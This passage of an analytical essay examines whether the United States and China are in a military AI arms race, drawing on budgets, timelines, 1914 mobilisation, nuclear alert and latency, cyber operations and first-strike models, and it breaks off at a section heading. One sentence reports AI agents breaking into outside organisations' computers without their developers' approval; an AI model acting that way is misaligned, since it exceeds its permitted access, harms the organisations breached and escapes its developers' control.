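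The most direct reference to China's build-up is in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), but it concerns Chinese forces in general. The department justified its two largest AI and drone requests without naming China. A Pentagon official defending the drone spending told DefenseScoop (2026) that the war in Ukraine had shown the value of drones that can fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers.

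DAWG's history offers stronger evidence of matching. DroneXL (2026) describes the office as the renamed home of Replicator, a programme for fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems. When Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator in August 2023, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. But that advantage was in conventional forces, so Replicator shows the United States using autonomy to offset Chinese ships and missiles, not to match Chinese AI.

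The clearest American imitation of a foreign weapon is LUCAS, an attack drone made by the American company SpektreWorks. It is a copy of Iran's Shahed, and American forces first used it in combat against Iran in March 2026, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*. The article also mentions American plans to use swarms of unmanned boats against a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but argues that the drone and these plans together are not enough to explain DAWG's $54.6 billion request.

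Chinese official documents also refer to the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, China's government accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and raising its own military spending. It also warned that China's armed forces faced a growing technological gap. The white paper is about as specific as the Pentagon's reference to China's build-up. It shows that rivalry with the United States shaped Chinese planning, but it doesn't identify an American AI system that China set out to match.

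In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found that the PLA's early thinking about AI in warfare drew on careful study of American military initiatives. This is evidence that American ideas reached the Chinese military. But armies routinely study foreign wars and programmes, and Chinese officers could learn from an American project whether their government had already decided to imitate it or to ignore it.

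The same caution applies to Chinese writing about the January 2026 memorandum and the Iran campaign. An article in a PLA newspaper about Maven would show that Chinese officers had noticed it, and perhaps that their superiors wanted readers to take it seriously. A later tender for a similar system, with the campaign as its stated justification, would be much better evidence that China was responding. PLA newspapers also have foreign readers, so their editors may exaggerate Chinese progress to deter the United States or play it down to avoid alarming anyone.

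### The "unilateral disarmament" argument

On 23 September 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States, Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's digital and AI work, rejected calls to slow AI development. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". If the United States slowed down and China did not, China could catch up or take the lead. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the United States would be the side that holds back alone and gets the worst result.

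The argument is about what China would do in the future, so it is not evidence that the United States has been responding to anything China has already done. Stanley also said the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. A country that is ahead can still speed up because its rival is catching up, but he didn't cite any Chinese military system that was doing so.

"Disarmament" overstates what most of the proposals would do. If companies stopped developing better models for six months, the Pentagon would keep every model it already had and could spend the time installing and testing them. "Unilateral" fits some proposals better than others. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. The bill would bind the United States but not China. He had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international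 pause, and Stanley's objection doesn't apply to that.

He has a stronger case against a long pause by the United States alone. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index, so if Chinese developers kept up their pace, a year-long American pause would put them about five months ahead. They might slow down without new American models to learn from, but a defence official can't assume they would.

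A lead in models helps the armed forces only if they can use those models. Stanley's argument is therefore stronger if the Pentagon really can deploy a new model within 30 days than if deployment takes years.

### Which programmes came first?

A programme can't be a response to something its planners did not yet know about. The order of events therefore rules out some claims of matching, although it can't prove any:

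| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven | |
| July 2017 | | The government publishes a national AI plan that includes military uses |
| July 2019 | | The defence white paper says intelligent warfare is on the horizon |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator | |
| 2024 | The Pentagon begins using Claude in connection with operations | |
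| February 2025 | | Norinco shows a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek |
| By October 2025 | | At least a dozen PLA tenders that year have mentioned DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens | |
| January 2026 | Hegseth sets the 30-day rule | |

The Chinese projects with DeepSeek came before GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule, so they can't be responses to either. They could be responses to earlier American programmes, but the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 explains their timing better. Norinco showed its military vehicle the following month. That is hardly enough time to design one, so the company had probably added a newly available model to a project already under way.

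China published its national AI plan three months after the United States started Project Maven. The plan could have been a response to Maven, but a government would normally need more than three months to write a national plan. It may instead have been a response to earlier American work or to civilian advances in AI.

It is similarly hard to tell whether the United States is responding to China. In spring 2025, Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* predicted that China's progress could make the United States speed up its military AI, setting off a feedback loop. A year later the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, which fits the prediction. But by then American companies were also spending enormous sums on data centres, and the Pentagon already had a problem with scattered chips, so it might well have made the request even without DeepSeek.

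The article also mentions Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI data centres that Trump announced in January 2025. The announcement came one day after DeepSeek released R1, so the companies involved must have been planning Stargate before then. Someone who knew only the year of each event could easily have mistaken Stargate for an American response to R1.

The order of events doesn't always show who responded to whom, because governments spy on each other. If Chinese intelligence had learned of plans for GenAI.mil in 2024, a Chinese programme that began in early 2025 could have been a response to them. There is no public evidence of this, but announcement dates alone can't rule it out.

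### A competition in adoption

Scharre thinks the two countries are competing to make better use of technology that both can obtain. He told Rodriguez that the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten, so US developers' lead of 6 to 12 months over China's meant nothing. In his view, armed forces have usually gained more from working out how to use a new weapon than from getting it first.

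In an invented example, American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers, but American forces take 60 months to put a new model to full use and Chinese forces take 36. American units would be using 60-month-old technology, while Chinese units would be using the equivalent of 43-month-old American technology (36 + 7). Chinese units would therefore be 17 months ahead, even though Chinese developers' newest models are worse. If both sides cut their delay to one month, American units would be seven months ahead.

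Permanent readiness would therefore undermine Scharre's reason for not worrying about small leads. A rival company's new model makes little difference to the military balance for years when armed forces are slow to adopt AI, but it could matter almost at once if they can use each model within a month.

Militaries may be slow to adopt AI. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Few countries adopted aircraft carriers, for example, because the ships were extremely expensive and navies had to learn a new way of fighting. AI is cheap to try when a company has already built the model, but using it to run a battle could mean changing ranks, training and the way officers give orders.

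In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argued that countries benefited most from technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, by spreading them widely. This took decades and required many people with the right skills, and the country that made the breakthrough did not necessarily gain the most. If AI follows this pattern, a Chinese model that briefly overtakes the best American one should matter less than the number of Chinese engineers and officers who can use AI.

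Both accounts rely on history, but software may spread faster than carriers or power stations did. GenAI.mil opened two months after Scharre gave his five-to-ten-year estimate and then spread to most of the Pentagon's staff, so the estimate is probably out of date for office work. But a soldier can use a chatbot to write a report without changing how the unit fights. If Horowitz is right, we would expect this mix of fast adoption in offices and slow adoption in combat units.

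### The case for calling it a race

Countries can also race to adopt AI. Hegseth's 30-day rule is an attempt to shorten the Pentagon's delay in adopting it. If China shortened its own delay in response, the two countries would be racing over readiness, and Wallace's spending test could miss that race completely.

Scharre accepts a version of this idea. In his 2021 article he rejected "arms race" as a description of AI spending but warned of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other. He borrowed the comparison from biology, where predators and prey can both get faster over generations without either gaining an advantage. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised the same problem when he asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' "Terminators" made worse decisions than humans but made them faster.

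*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes arms-race dynamics as "already observable", citing the spread of battle-tested AI systems and a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share knowledge. It argues that smaller wars speed up the competition by showing the great powers what works.

This is plausible, and the American response to the war in Ukraine is a good example. But if Washington and Beijing both buy drones because they have watched the same war, they are modernising in parallel. It becomes a race if China then buys more because the United States has bought so many, and there is least evidence for that step.

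The public evidence therefore fits "a competition in adoption" better than "an arms race". The two countries clearly see each other as military rivals, and Replicator shows that one side's forces can prompt the other to build autonomous systems. But only a series of such responses, in both directions, would show that they are in an AI arms race.

### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", a programme whose details are classified. Scharre says even the Pentagon doesn't have a good figure for its total spending on AI. China publishes its total defence budget but no comparable breakdown for AI, and some PLA contracts are classified.

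Public figures therefore don't show whether China's military AI spending is growing normally, and nobody can say with confidence which country spends more. Comparing American budget requests with Chinese contracts would make the United States look far ahead, but it would set what the US government hopes to spend against only the fraction of purchases that China chooses to reveal.

Secrecy also distorts the evidence on whether the two countries are matching each other's systems. Officials gain from talking publicly about a general race, but a government that learns of a secret foreign system through espionage has good reason not to mention it, because doing so could expose its source. The public record therefore probably contains too many vague references to rivalry and too few specific ones that would prove one country was responding to the other.

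A government can also respond to something its rival doesn't have. Scharre notes that before Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, its interest in chemical weapons came partly from fears about French work on gas. Both sides ended up using gas, which added to their soldiers' suffering and gave neither side a significant military advantage.

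## What do earlier forces kept permanently ready show?

States have long kept armies, missiles, bomb-making plants and access to foreign computer networks ready for use against each other. Rivals often responded by developing similar capabilities, but rarely matched them fully. Only one of these cases, the mobilisation of 1914, ended in a great-power war, and historians still disagree about how much readiness contributed to it. These cases are evidence about AI only by analogy, and some are much closer analogies than others.

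### Mobilisation in 1914

The European armies of 1914 kept only part of their wartime strength in uniform. They relied on reservists, railway timetables and war plans to multiply in size within about two weeks. They were more like an AI model that is installed but switched off than one in daily use.

France and Russia had agreed that if the countries of the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) began to mobilise, both would respond by rapidly concentrating their own forces. Russia promised at least 700,000 to 800,000 men and France 1.3 million, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*.

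*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) makes the best-known argument that this readiness helped cause the war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but most European leaders believed attack had become easier, which made a small head start look decisive. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

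In Van Evera's account, the incentive to move first depends on how long a state can keep its preparations secret, how much they change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, moving first gains nothing. In July 1914 rivals detected most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and took one or two days to respond, so he puts the largest possible head start at roughly two to four days. By Joffre's rule, that head start was worth 20 to 48 miles of territory. The leaders judged its length fairly accurately but greatly overestimated what an army could do with it.

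They also acted as if secrecy was useful. Van Evera lists five moves that could have been preemptive, meaning that a state made them to act before its enemy did. Russia, France and Germany tried to hide four of the five. But he concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". Governments also gave each other several open warnings, and France delayed its full mobilisation until Germany had issued ultimatums.

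Germany's plan left the least room for delay. Other armies could mobilise and then wait, but German mobilisation meant war. The army had to capture the Belgian fortress of Liège and its railway junction almost immediately, before the Belgians could prepare, or the advance on France would fail.

The ability to respond quickly could also give a government less reason to rush. Germany's war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed at one point willing to let Germany mobilise two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish first. This is only slight evidence, since he argued for moving early at other times.

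### Did the timetables take over?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules forced unwilling politicians into war. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, he argues that the leaders understood the risks. Russia decided on far-reaching preparations on 24 and 25 July 1914, and tried to hide them because it knew that Germany might react. Germany planned to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so every day of undetected Russian preparation made that plan less likely to work.

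The preparations also started the bargaining. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, kept backing Austria until he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation. At 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. About 15 hours later, Russia ordered general mobilisation. Trachtenberg largely accepts that this order cut the negotiations short, but he points out that there would have been little negotiation without the threat of war.

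If the timetables didn't cause the war, Germany's fear of the future may have. Russia was enlarging its peacetime army by 40% over four years and building railways that would bring it to the frontier sooner. German generals thought they could still win in 1914 but not in two or three years. Bethmann later admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. The railways are a case of readiness provoking a rival, but they did so before they were finished, and they made German leaders want to fight soon.

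Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris. A senior French general wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion for war. Two of Trachtenberg's critics in the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think the parallel is superficial. Copeland argues that France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, while Germany wanted war because it feared it would decline years later. If Copeland is right, the exact order of the mobilisations matters much less than what each government wanted.

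Two other facts count against the idea that the need for speed left leaders no choice. Moltke and some of his colleagues privately expected a long and gruelling war, which doesn't fit well with a simple faith in quick victory. Politicians also gave up military advantages when it suited them. France's president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that Germany would look like the aggressor. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the need to justify a defensive war took priority over the benefits of a sudden strike.

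Readiness probably left leaders very little time to change their minds, rather than making them want war. Fifteen hours was not enough for Berlin to persuade its ally to change course. Faster armies would have left even less time, unless their speed had made the slower side confident enough to wait.

Van Evera later tested a broader claim, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. He examined Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789 and ancient China, and concluded that the claim explains a great deal. For AI, this suggests asking what a lead would be worth as well as how long it would last. A state that could use a few days' lead only to read its rival's documents sooner would have little reason to start a war over it.

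### Nuclear missiles on alert

Nuclear forces are the clearest example of weapons kept ready around the clock. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles that crews can launch within minutes of an order, and Russia also keeps missiles on alert. But the Soviet Union did not match the American practice of keeping bombers armed and ready to take off, which lasted for most of the Cold War.

Both sides also raised their alert levels in crises. American forces have gone to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level, only once, during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union increased the readiness of its nuclear rocket forces during its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, the 1973 Middle East war and periods of tension between 1982 and 1984. None of these alerts led to nuclear war. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, explains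 that an alert can give pilots or local commanders the power to launch. This raises the chance of an accident, which is partly why an alert makes a threat believable.

In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued against keeping nuclear missiles ready for immediate launch. A president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles, and in 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. If crews stored warheads away from their missiles, or removed a vital part, a launch would take hours or days, leaving time to discover that a warning was false.

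The main objection to lower alert rates is that a crisis would set off a race to return forces to alert. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2010 rejected lower rates partly because an enemy might attack before the United States had finished restoring its forces. Suppose A and B each need 24 hours to restore their missiles, and B notices A's preparations after six hours and starts its own. A will be ready six hours before B. If A could destroy B's missiles in that time, A has a reason to strike and B has a reason to start restoring its missiles at the first rumour, much as the European powers had reason to mobilise early in July 1914.

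Which danger is greater depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose permanent alert carries a 0.1% chance of accidental war each year, and standing down cuts this to 0.02%. Suppose also that each year has a 5% chance of a crisis serious enough to start a race to restore alert. If one race in a hundred ended in nuclear war, standing down would still be safer, with a total risk of 0.07% a year. If two in a hundred did, the total would be 0.12%, and permanent alert would be safer.

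The objection is much weaker if some of B's weapons would survive an attack. With submarines hidden at sea, B can retaliate however far behind its land-based missiles are, so A gains little from its six hours. A long delay is dangerous mainly when the enemy can destroy the force before it is ready. The equivalent for AI would be spare copies of a model on separate, well-protected computers. A state could then keep its AI switched off without fearing that one attack would destroy every copy.

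Rivals have also matched a reduction in readiness. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Eight days later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that about 500 Soviet missiles would stand down. The Cold War was ending by then, so both governments had unusually good reasons to reduce readiness. No crisis has since tested what would happen if they tried to restore those forces quickly.

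### The ability to build a bomb

Some states keep the means of making a nuclear weapon but stop well short of building one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, and studying it helps show whether a state can get some of the benefits of a capability without having it ready.

Nuclear latency has a measure of readiness that AI lacks. This measure, breakout time, is an estimate of how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, puts that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235 enriched to 90%, so a country whose plants could make 5 kg a week would be five weeks away. A rival can compare that with the time it needs to respond, much as in Betts's test of military readiness.

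*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists all the plants the two researchers could find that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium between 1939 and 2012. They searched the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, required at least two independent sources for each plant, and found 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons, while the other 21, about two-thirds, could have but did not.

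Latency also did not keep spreading. The number of states with working plants has been fairly steady since the early 1970s, and the number of plants peaked in 1987 at 99, across 22 countries. If each new latent state had pushed its rivals to follow, both numbers should have kept rising. Treaties and export controls probably helped stop the increase, and AI has far fewer of either.

The results depend on what counts as nuclear latency. Before Fuhrmann and Tkach, estimates of the number of latent states ranged from 34 to 69. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the top score in 2001 on one index based on reactors, industry and other general resources, though none of them could make the material for a bomb. Counting engineers and data centres could overstate AI readiness in the same way. Fuhrmann and Tkach's main definition instead counts a state as latent if it has a single working plant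 for making bomb material, even a laboratory one that could produce only small amounts.

Using this definition, they found that latent states were less likely to become targets in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They called the evidence preliminary. Part of the difference could come from which countries build such plants. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands are latent, but they are also rich and have powerful allies, which is reason enough not to attack them.

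In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark weigh this deterrent effect against the risk that a state building enrichment plants could attract sanctions or a preventive strike before it has a weapon to defend itself with. They test for both effects across a range of military and bargaining outcomes. Researchers remain divided over whether latency deters other states or provokes them. Iran is the obvious example of provocation, since Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

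Rivals can also respond by seeking cooperation. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found that the United States made more cooperative overtures to states that openly had laboratory-scale plants. The study can't prove that the plants caused the overtures, but their openness and small scale may have made it easier to offer a deal than to make a threat.

Fuhrmann's later work, including the chapter on latent deterrence, explains how a state that could build nuclear weapons but has none can influence others. It can threaten to build a bomb if they push it too far, threaten to build one after an attack and retaliate later, or leave them unsure whether it already has one. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Fuhrmann thinks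 such threats can make a state safer but are hard to use well, so he disagrees both with those who dismiss latency and with those who consider it as good as an arsenal.

Kukoč's threat included a promise that Yugoslavia would stay unarmed if others left it alone. A state that already uses its most capable AI every day can't make the same promise. It can only promise not to use the AI for an attack, a promise its rival would struggle to check.

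### Standing access to rivals' networks

Of the four cases, cyber operations are the most like AI. A state that wants to be able to switch off a rival's power station in a crisis usually has to break into the network months beforehand, learn how it works and keep the access secret. Being ready to attack therefore means breaking into a rival's networks in peacetime.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argued that this makes the security dilemma worse. A state may also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what its rival's hackers are planning. The victim can't be sure whether an intruder in its systems is spying or starting an attack. If the victim responds by breaking into the intruder's networks, the intruder faces the same problem.

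In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", under which its teams operate continuously against rivals, often in foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack. Critics feared this would lead to escalation. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who helped develop the idea, expected that rivals would instead learn how much the other side would tolerate.

So far, the worst fears have not come true. Around the American elections in November 2018, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organisation known for spreading propaganda online. No serious Russian retaliation is publicly known. This fits the earlier record. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely led to serious escalation.

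That is weaker support for the policy than it seems. Nearly all of Valeriano and Jensen's evidence comes from before 2018, when the United States was more restrained. Russia could also have retaliated secretly, or much later in a way that nobody connected with the original operation. Access that causes no trouble in quiet years could still be dangerous if discovered during a crisis, when it would look like preparation for war.

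Some evidence suggests that China matched the new American policy, but the dates are inconclusive. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks in the United States for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. The earliest break-ins would therefore date from early 2019 or before, which would fit a response to the policy. But Chinese hackers had already broken into American gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013, so China probably didn't need the American policy to prompt the later break-ins.

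In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offer a reason why cyber attacks have rarely led to escalation. The attacks take a long time to prepare, often have limited effects and may fail when a government most needs them, so a state that wants to retaliate quickly and forcefully usually has better options. Frontier AI may weaken this argument. If a model can find a way into a network in a day instead of six months, a state can use a cyber attack to retaliate during the crisis.

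The same change could make standing access less necessary. A state that can break in quickly doesn't have to hide in its rival's power grid for years. The rival would then have fewer intrusions to discover in peacetime, but also less warning that an attack was possible.

### Do arms races come before wars?

Case studies can't show how often a military build-up ends in war. Michael Wallace, whose spending thresholds Scharre later used, tried to find out in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked which ones had followed an arms race. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and got a very different answer:

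| | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% (23) | 71 | 4% (3) |
| Diehl | 12 | 25% (3) | 74 | 14% (10) |

Much of the gap comes from how the two men counted. Wallace counted each pair of opposing countries in a large war as a separate dispute, so a war between two powers and three others could count six times. His measure could also classify a very fast build-up by one side as an arms race. Diehl combined the pairs and counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. Under Diehl's rules, arms races still seem somewhat dangerous, but the result depends on only three wars. If one of those disputes had ended peacefully, the share of arms-race disputes that led to war would have fallen from 25% to 17%.

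Susan Sample tried to resolve the debate in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She found that build-ups by both sides made a great-power dispute more likely to become a war. Her later work found that this link was much weaker after 1945. Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason, one that would also apply to the United States and China.

These studies share a selection problem. They start with disputes, so they leave out any build-up that frightened both sides into avoiding one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race, 10 of them get into a dispute and 5 of those disputes become wars. Another 100 pairs have no arms race, 40 get into a dispute and 8 of those disputes become wars. Arms races would look more dangerous in a study of these disputes, because 50% of the disputes with an arms race become wars, compared with 20% of those without. But across all 200 pairs, those with arms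 races go to war less often (5% compared with 8%).

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), avoided this selection problem by identifying arms races between rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races went with more disputes and more wars, so the selection problem does not seem to explain the whole link. The cause is still uncertain, because countries that expect war have good reason to arm first, and they look the same in the data as countries whose arming caused the war.

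None of these studies measures readiness, which can change while military spending stays the same. They give reason to take the danger of arms races seriously, but they can't show whether faster AI deployment adds to it.

### What the cases share, and where AI differs

In all four cases, readiness was most dangerous when leaders thought a short head start could decide the outcome, or when the side that fell behind had nothing that would survive until it caught up. Rivals often matched each other's readiness, but most states able to build a nuclear bomb never built one, and the Soviet Union did not copy every American alert. A state's intentions mattered at least as much as its speed.

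Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because the differences show which old solutions won't work. AI differs from the four cases in several ways that matter:

| | How long it stays current | Who controls it | What a rival can see | Likely harm if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation plans | About a year | Armies | Call-up notices and troop trains | A general war |
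| Missiles on alert | Decades | Armed forces | Silos and bombers, but few submarines at sea | Destroyed cities |
| Nuclear latency | Decades | Mostly governments | Declared plants that inspectors visit | None until there is a bomb |
| Access to networks | Until the victim finds or blocks it | Spies and military hackers | Nothing, unless it discovers the intrusion | Disruption, often temporary |
| Frontier AI | Months | Mostly companies | Public releases and some contracts | Anything from a bad report to a major attack |

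When systems become outdated quickly, periods of advantage are more frequent but shorter. German generals in 1914 thought they had two or three years before Russia became too strong, which was long enough to plan a war. Leading AI models have recently kept their lead for about seven weeks. A government that needs six months to prepare an attack can't exploit a lead like that, although it might worry more often about the next one. The danger would be greater if a lead became permanent, as some people expect with much more powerful systems.

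Frontier AI is harder to stand down than bombers were because civilian companies own it. President George H. W. Bush could order bombers off alert in a day because they belonged to the Air Force and had no other use. AI companies run the same models that governments use for millions of ordinary customers. A government could disconnect its own users, but the models, chips and engineers would still be in place, so its rival would have little reason to feel safer.

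Russia announced its 1914 mobilisation on red posters, and the German ambassador took one to the Russian foreign ministry. A defence ministry won't publicly announce that it has given a model new permissions. Rivals might stay calm because they can't react to a change they don't know about, but discovering it late can make them more nervous the next time. In 1912 Russian officers were horrified to learn that Austria had secretly mobilised near their border, and the memory made them less willing to delay in July 1914.

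Most uses of AI also do far less damage than a nuclear missile, and the effects of many can be reversed. A state that expects a cyber attack to cut off its electricity for a week has much less reason to strike first than one that expects to lose its cities. It may also be more willing to use its own AI, because the consequences seem bearable. Evidence from cyber operations suggests this would lead to frequent small attacks and few wars. That evidence would be much less relevant to AI that could find or disable nuclear forces, because a state that feared losing those forces would have the same reason to act quickly as a missile commander with minutes to decide.

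## Can permanent readiness turn rivalry into a crisis or an attack?

No state is publicly known to have attacked another because of how ready the other's AI was. Such an attack might be preemptive, because a strike by the rival seems imminent, or preventive, because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. A mistake by people or software might also start a fight that neither government wanted. The evidence on deliberate attacks consists of models and analogies with nuclear weapons. There is some direct evidence on mistakes, because AI agents have already broken into outside organisations' computers without their developers' approval.

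### Striking first out of fear

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out how strongly the United States or the Soviet Union would have to expect an attack before striking first became its better choice. Suppose a state loses nothing if there is peace, 30 if it strikes first, because the rival hits back, and 50 if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of an attack at q, its expected loss is 50q if it waits and 30 if it strikes. It therefore does better to strike when q is above 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, a threshold Ellsberg called the "critical risk".

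Now suppose the rival keeps frontier AI permanently ready and could use it to shut down far more of the state's power and communications in the first hours of a war. The state's loss from being struck rises to 90, so the threshold falls to 30 ÷ 90, or one third. After a warning that suggests a 40% chance of attack, the state would previously have waited, but it now has a reason to strike, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

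A state's own readiness can have the same effect. An army whose officers use a model every day to plan supplies and choose targets loses more when the model stops working than an army that never used one.

Each side also has to consider what the other fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, even between two rational players who understand their situation. Suppose, for example, that each state thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Neither knows how much the other would lose by striking first, and each thinks any loss from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

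If being struck costs 50, a 5% fear makes waiting cost 2.5 on average. A rival whose first strike would cost less than 2.5 therefore has a reason to strike, and there is a 1 in 40 chance that it is in this position. That raises the fear on both sides, which gives slightly more cautious rivals a reason to strike too:

| Chance of attack | If being struck costs 50 | If being struck costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
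| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After one round of reasoning | 7% | 9% |
| After two rounds | 9% | 13% |
| Where it settles | 10% | 34% |

If being struck cost 100, the fear would keep growing until each side was certain that the other would attack.

Real governments don't reason so mechanically. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 led to no attack, so leaders can wait through a frightening warning. False alarms and hurried alerts have happened, but it is conjecture that AI readiness increases the harm of being struck enough to change what a government does.

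### When readiness makes a first strike useless

Readiness can also raise the cost of striking first. If the victim's AI survives the attack and can be used to hit back at once, the attacker gains much less:

| | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Chance of attack above which a state should strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's AI is ready | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Both are ready, but a first strike would disable the victim's AI | 30 | 90 | 33% |
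| Both are ready, and the victim could still hit back | 80 | 90 | 89% |

If the loss from striking first also reached 90, a state would gain nothing by striking even if it were certain that an attack was coming. Ellsberg wanted American nuclear forces to approach this point and suggested replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines, mobile missiles and bombers already in the air.

Schelling's example of what to avoid was a plan to put fixed, unprotected, slow-to-launch missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, but they could do great damage if the United States fired first. They would therefore make striking first more attractive to the Americans and being struck worse for the Soviets, which would make both sides more likely to attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted strategic forces that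 did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory". Running all of a state's offensive cyber operations from a single unprotected data centre would be a mistake similar to the missile plan.

Surviving an attack usually requires having more of something, which can conflict with disarmament. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the danger of surprise attack can be a reason to allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose an attack has an independent 80% chance of disabling each site that hosts a state's AI. A state with four sites has a 41% chance of losing them all, compared with about 1% for a state with 20.

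However, that calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, which is more plausible for missiles than for software. Twenty copies of one model have the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy may be able to disable them all. A state would need different models on separate networks to make the failures independent. The Pentagon's decision to clear eight suppliers instead of one may therefore make its AI harder to disable.

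In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) propose a broader version of this. They argue that AI may find weaknesses in existing forces faster than engineers can fix them, since even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They would therefore prepare many different ways of responding, so that no single breakthrough could prevent them all. They accept that this could invite a destabilising arms race. They also have an interest in the proposal, since two of them work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that would presumably develop some of these options.

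Existing nuclear deterrents may be enough to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker can't test its plan in advance. If he is right, striking first remains ruinous however ready either side's AI is.

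Fearon also thinks cyber weapons could make leaders more cautious, because neither side can be sure its own systems will work in a complicated operation. But this helps only if leaders suspect their systems are compromised. Rendall and colleagues describe a case in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems, and both sides expect to win. They also warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

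### Striking before the rival pulls ahead

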